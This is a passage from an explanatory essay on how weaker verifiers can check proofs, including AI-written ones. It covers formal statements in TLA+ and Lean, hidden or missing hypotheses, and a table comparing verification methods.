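A proof checker cannot rely on such a convention. Lamport wrote a machine-checked version of the example in his own formal language, TLA+, and had to add a < b explicitly. He assumed the Mean Value Theorem without proving it, so copying Spivak's wording would have given the checker a false assumption, from which valid steps can prove anything.

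If Lamport had also been required to prove the theorem, the proof would have failed and revealed the missing condition. A statement that is true but too weak can still be proved, so the proof doesn't reveal the omission. In the study of AI proofs of Euclid described earlier, two of the propositions had apparently lost a sentence about cubes. A formal proof of the shortened versions could be correct and still leave half of Euclid's claim unproved.

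Formal definitions can also differ from ordinary usage. In Lean's main mathematical library, the square root of a negative number is 0, because every function there must return some value. So in Lean √x = 0 is true for every negative x, whereas a student would give 0 as the only solution.

People can test a formal statement without reading its proof by trying extreme cases, such as a = b, and looking up the definitions of the terms it uses. Writing the formal statement before seeing the solution also helps, for the same reason that answering first does. If the solver both writes the statement and explains it in plain language, the solver is again framing the question.

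### What each method asks of a weak verifier

| Method | What the verifier must be able to do | Where it fits best |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted instructions | Recognise an error once directed to look for it | Written proofs within the verifier's understanding |
| Structured proofs | Judge small steps and confirm that the claim matches the problem | Long arguments with many details |
| Training for legibility | Follow a simplified solution and resist polished errors | Subjects where developers know enough answers to train with |
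| Machine-checked proofs | Understand the formal statement and its definitions | Mathematics and software with exact requirements |

Machine checking helps most when the verifier is much weaker than the solver, because the length and difficulty of the proof no longer matter. But the verifier must still understand the statement being proved, and may lack the skill to do so. Lamport defined intervals, limits, continuity and derivatives in only 19 lines, yet Spivak's book does not define a derivative until page 127. Understanding the statement of a research problem could take years of study.

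The other methods also work on arguments that nobody has translated into a formal language, including most of what people ask AI models to check. They can show that a diagnosis contradicts itself or skips a step. But if the diagnosis rests on a false claim about a drug, the verifier still has to know that the claim is false or look it up.
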